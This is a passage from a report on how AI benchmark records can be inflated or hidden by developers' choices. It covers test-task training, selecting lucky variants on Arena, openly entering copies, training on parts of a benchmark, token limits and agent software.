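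Estimating the missing scores is only a partial solution. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts them from a model's other results, but notes that published scores are concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks. The usual mathematical guarantees for such predictions assume that scores are missing at random. The method also aims for a rough estimate of a model's score, which isn't precise enough to tell whether the model would have beaten a record by one point. To find that out, an evaluator has to choose the benchmarks in advance, test every leading model with comparable settings and publish all the results, including scores that fall just short of the record.

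## Experiments that change training, selection or compute

Published scores come from models that differ in their data, size, training and test settings, so even a careful comparison leaves several possible explanations. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these and keep the rest fixed. They mostly have to use small open-weight models, because outsiders can't retrain the closed models that set the records.

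### Giving every model the same training

A developer can prepare a model for the kind of task in a benchmark without showing it any test questions, for example by adding exam-style questions to its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They study models released up to 2024, when developers were competing on MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

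They took 56 open-weight models that had received only their initial training and divided them at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention such preparation. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

score = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the compute used in training, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

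Next, they trained all 56 models further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare them for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant.

They also created such an advantage on purpose by giving some of the older models extra training. These versions led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. When both groups then received the same training, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

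Newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more, and memorized test questions probably don't explain their original advantage. MMLU normally gives the model four answers to choose from. In the "cloze" format, the evaluator shows only the question and checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. On the same questions, newer models led by about 7 points in the multiple-choice format and less than 1 in the cloze format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze format, and newer models had almost no advantage on them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote them as multiple-choice tests, newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

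The extra training reduced the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at a given level of compute to about a sixth of its original size. But the adjusted scores still rose steadily with compute, so a developer that used more compute could still build a better model. The result is evidence that narrow fitting inflated progress among these open-weight models, not that their ability had reached a plateau.

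Equal scores after extra training also don't prove that the models were equally able before it. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach a model both mathematics and the format of a mathematics test, so a weaker model may have caught up by learning the mathematics during the extra training.

#### Follow-ups

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained models. After this training, the average agreement between benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks then put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

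After the training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This supports the ECI's assumption that one number can describe most of a model's ability, and it suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes them much easier to rank than a few leading models within two points of each other. Rankings also can't show whether the best model is improving, because they would be the same if every model improved equally or none improved.

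One small mathematics model's score on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset its 1,000 training examples came from, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026). Wang and Heckel therefore developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model is first trained on that question. It then answers each benchmark question many times, without seeing the answer key, and training rewards it for agreeing with its most common answer.

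Wang and Heckel gave the same practice to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, these versions had beaten the original by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the gap almost disappeared, except for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept a consistent lead.

Training on the test questions could inflate the scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But this extra training also teaches reasoning, so it may have given the original model the same skill as the others instead of revealing one it already had. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, which suggests that the method can leave some real improvements intact. A record holder is therefore more likely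 to be the more capable model if it keeps its lead after all the models get the same extra training.

#### Choosing data that resembles the test

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests a less direct way of preparing a model for benchmarks, which is to train it on the documents most similar to benchmark examples. The researchers took these examples only from the benchmarks' training sets and removed test questions from the data. Across more than 500 models, selecting documents this way had the same effect on scores as multiplying training compute by 1.8 to 2.8, compared with the best existing selection methods.

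A developer could use a gain of that size to pass a close rival without a larger training run. The best selection became less strict as models grew, from the top 3% of documents at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³, because larger models benefit from more varied data. The experiment shows that developers can raise scores considerably just by changing which data they train on. It can't show how much the leading developers already do this, or how much of the gain is narrow.

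### Choosing the luckiest of many variants

A developer can also raise a published score without further training by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

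To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but the same noise gives a developer who enters several copies a better chance of a high score. The intervals extend about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

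#### What the best of N gains from noise

If N equally good variants have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected gain from choosing the best score is

expected gain = m(N) × standard error

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Arena score is roughly 347/√votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

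| Variants tested | m(N) | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants and as about 50 from 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Even a modest gain like this matters at the top of the leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes, a gap of about 56 points.

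Real variants differ, so a developer also gains by finding the one that is actually better. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. A score that rises for this reason reflects a better product, at least for Arena's voters.

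#### How long the luck lasts

New votes gradually remove the part of an Arena score that is due to luck. Arena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. At that point, the top score among 27 equally good variants would be about 16 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, the error would fall to about 8 points. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

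A benchmark with fixed questions gets no new votes that could correct a lucky score, so the score can stay in the record permanently. On GPQA Diamond, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the errors of 27 variants have a correlation of 0.5 because they answer the same questions, luck would still add about 3 points to the best score.

Parallel testing may also explain some very fast lead changes. Google took first place on Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI replaced it on November 20, and Google retook first place a day later with another version of Gemini. Singh and colleagues consider this implausible unless Google was testing several variants at once. But a developer with several variants of similar quality doesn't necessarily have a much stronger model in reserve.

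Arena and its critics still disagree about fairness. Arena first said that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, that a developer could test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and keep the other scores secret. Arena later replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

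#### Training on Arena's questions

Private testing also gives developers more of the questions that Arena's users ask. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from Arena. They scored each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, by having a language model compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

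| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is a clear example of narrow fitting relative to MMLU, although a model can become more useful in conversation without learning more facts. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model's Arena score would rise as much. The experiment also doesn't show that Meta or anyone else trained on the data this way.

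### Entering copies in public

A developer can benefit from luck even if every score is public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* considers developers who openly enter several copies of one model and care only about the rank of the best copy. If n developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance of coming first. A developer that enters k copies instead has a chance of

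k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, one that enters ten copies raises its chance from 10% to 53%.

The researchers then simulated votes, treating Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true abilities. With one extra copy, some models moved up seven places or more. The benefit was larger in categories with fewer votes and for models whose scores were close to those of many other models.

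One proposal is for developers to rank their own models before the votes come in. If a model then scores higher than one its developer had ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and names the first as its best. If the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,510, both get 1,500. The developer's best score is therefore always the first copy's, so entering a second copy gives it no extra chance of a high score. But a developer can wrongly rank models that are truly different, so one version of the rule applies only when the models' confidence intervals overlap.

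Extra copies can change which model leads and make the top of a leaderboard look crowded, even if no new model is better than the old ones. The simulation can't show how often developers do this on purpose, because it holds every model's ability fixed and adds the copies artificially.

### Training on part of a benchmark

Many benchmarks combine the results of separate tests, and a developer can take first place without doing well on all of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else.

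When the overall score is a simple average, the best strategy is to start with the parts where the model has the most room to improve. A model 1 point behind the leader on MMLU's 57-subject average needs 57 more points in total. If it scores 43% in its weakest subject, raising that score to 100% by training on that subject alone would tie it with the leader.

Gordienko and colleagues compared the average with other ways of combining the results. One is the mean win rate, which takes the share of rivals that a model matches or beats in each part and averages those shares. It limits the benefit of a huge gain in one part, because further gains there add nothing once the model matches or beats every rival. The table gives the number of parts that the median model would have to train on.

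| Benchmark | Models | Parts | Average score | Median score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |

The median model is far from the record, but models near the top need much less training to reach it. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%), including the current leader, could lead the table by average score with training on five or fewer subjects. By mean win rate, only one model could, which must be the current leader.

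These numbers show how easily a benchmark could be rigged, but they are not evidence that anyone has rigged it. Real training would rarely raise a score to 100% and might lower scores in other subjects, so developers would usually need to cover more subjects than calculated. The calculation still supports the earlier theoretical point that developers are most tempted to train for the test when scores are close. A model that takes the record through sudden gains in a few subjects therefore deserves a closer audit than one that improves in all of them.

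### Giving models more tokens

A record can also flatten because the test stops models before they finish. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or word fragments) a model can read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. Their main experiment used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. It could submit many answers in each attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was correct.

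| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain beyond the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

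The gains can't be compared directly, because the new limit was 78 times the usual one for Humanity's Last Exam and less than twice the usual one for SWE-bench Pro. To judge whether scores had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They counted a score as levelling off if its gain fell below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual limit. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at the new limit, as were all ten models on a set of hacking tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

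If a score rises when a model gets more tokens, the test's token limit was holding it down. If the score stays flat, the model may lack the ability, the benchmark may have faulty questions or grading, or the test may not let the model make good use of the extra tokens. On a simulated attack on a company network, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 apparently couldn't get much further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

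The interpretation of flat HealthBench scores can depend heavily on the set-up. Giving models more tokens barely helped, but letting them submit several answers raised the share of answers above a fixed quality threshold by 14 points. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the flat scores reflect missing medical knowledge, a limit of the grader or an unsuitable set-up.

#### What token limits can hide

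Low token limits can hide progress because newer models make better use of extra tokens on some tasks. Suppose an old and a new model both score 50% with 1 million tokens, but with 10 million the old one scores 52% and the new one 65%. If 1 million is the usual limit, the record would be flat, although the new model can solve many more problems with the higher limit. Comparing the old model at 1 million tokens with the new one at 10 million would overstate progress, because some of the gain would come from the larger limit. Both models should therefore be tested over the same range of limits.

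Some of the gains also come from having more chances to guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Someone asking a model such a question usually can't tell it which answers are wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 problems. Newer models may also have seen some of the 12 in training.

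The experiment changes only the computing power used during the test. Training with more computing power would be a better check on whether developers are holding back ability, but only the developers could do this with their leading models.

### Changing the agent software

On coding benchmarks, a model works through agent software that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. The software also controls what stays in the model's limited working memory and when the attempt ends. Epoch AI found that changing this software can move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, more than twice the rise in the record score between August 2025 and February 2026.

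A new record on such a benchmark may therefore be partly due to the software. A developer that wants to pass the leader by a point could improve the software without changing the model, much as Microsoft used better prompts to pass Gemini Ultra on MMLU. A flat record is also ambiguous, because a better model can score no higher than the old one if its software suits it badly.

Using the same software for every model removes one difference between them but may favour the models it suits. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple program throughout and warn that other software could change their results. An evaluator could instead try several programs with each model and publish every score, not only the best.

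To investigate a period when the top score stayed flat, an evaluator could run the model that led at the start of the period and the newest model with the same set of programs and the same range of token limits. If the newer model scores higher than the older one at higher limits or with better programs, the usual test missed progress. If the two score about the same throughout, a capability plateau becomes more likely, but the evaluator would still have to check the questions for errors and try a harder benchmark.
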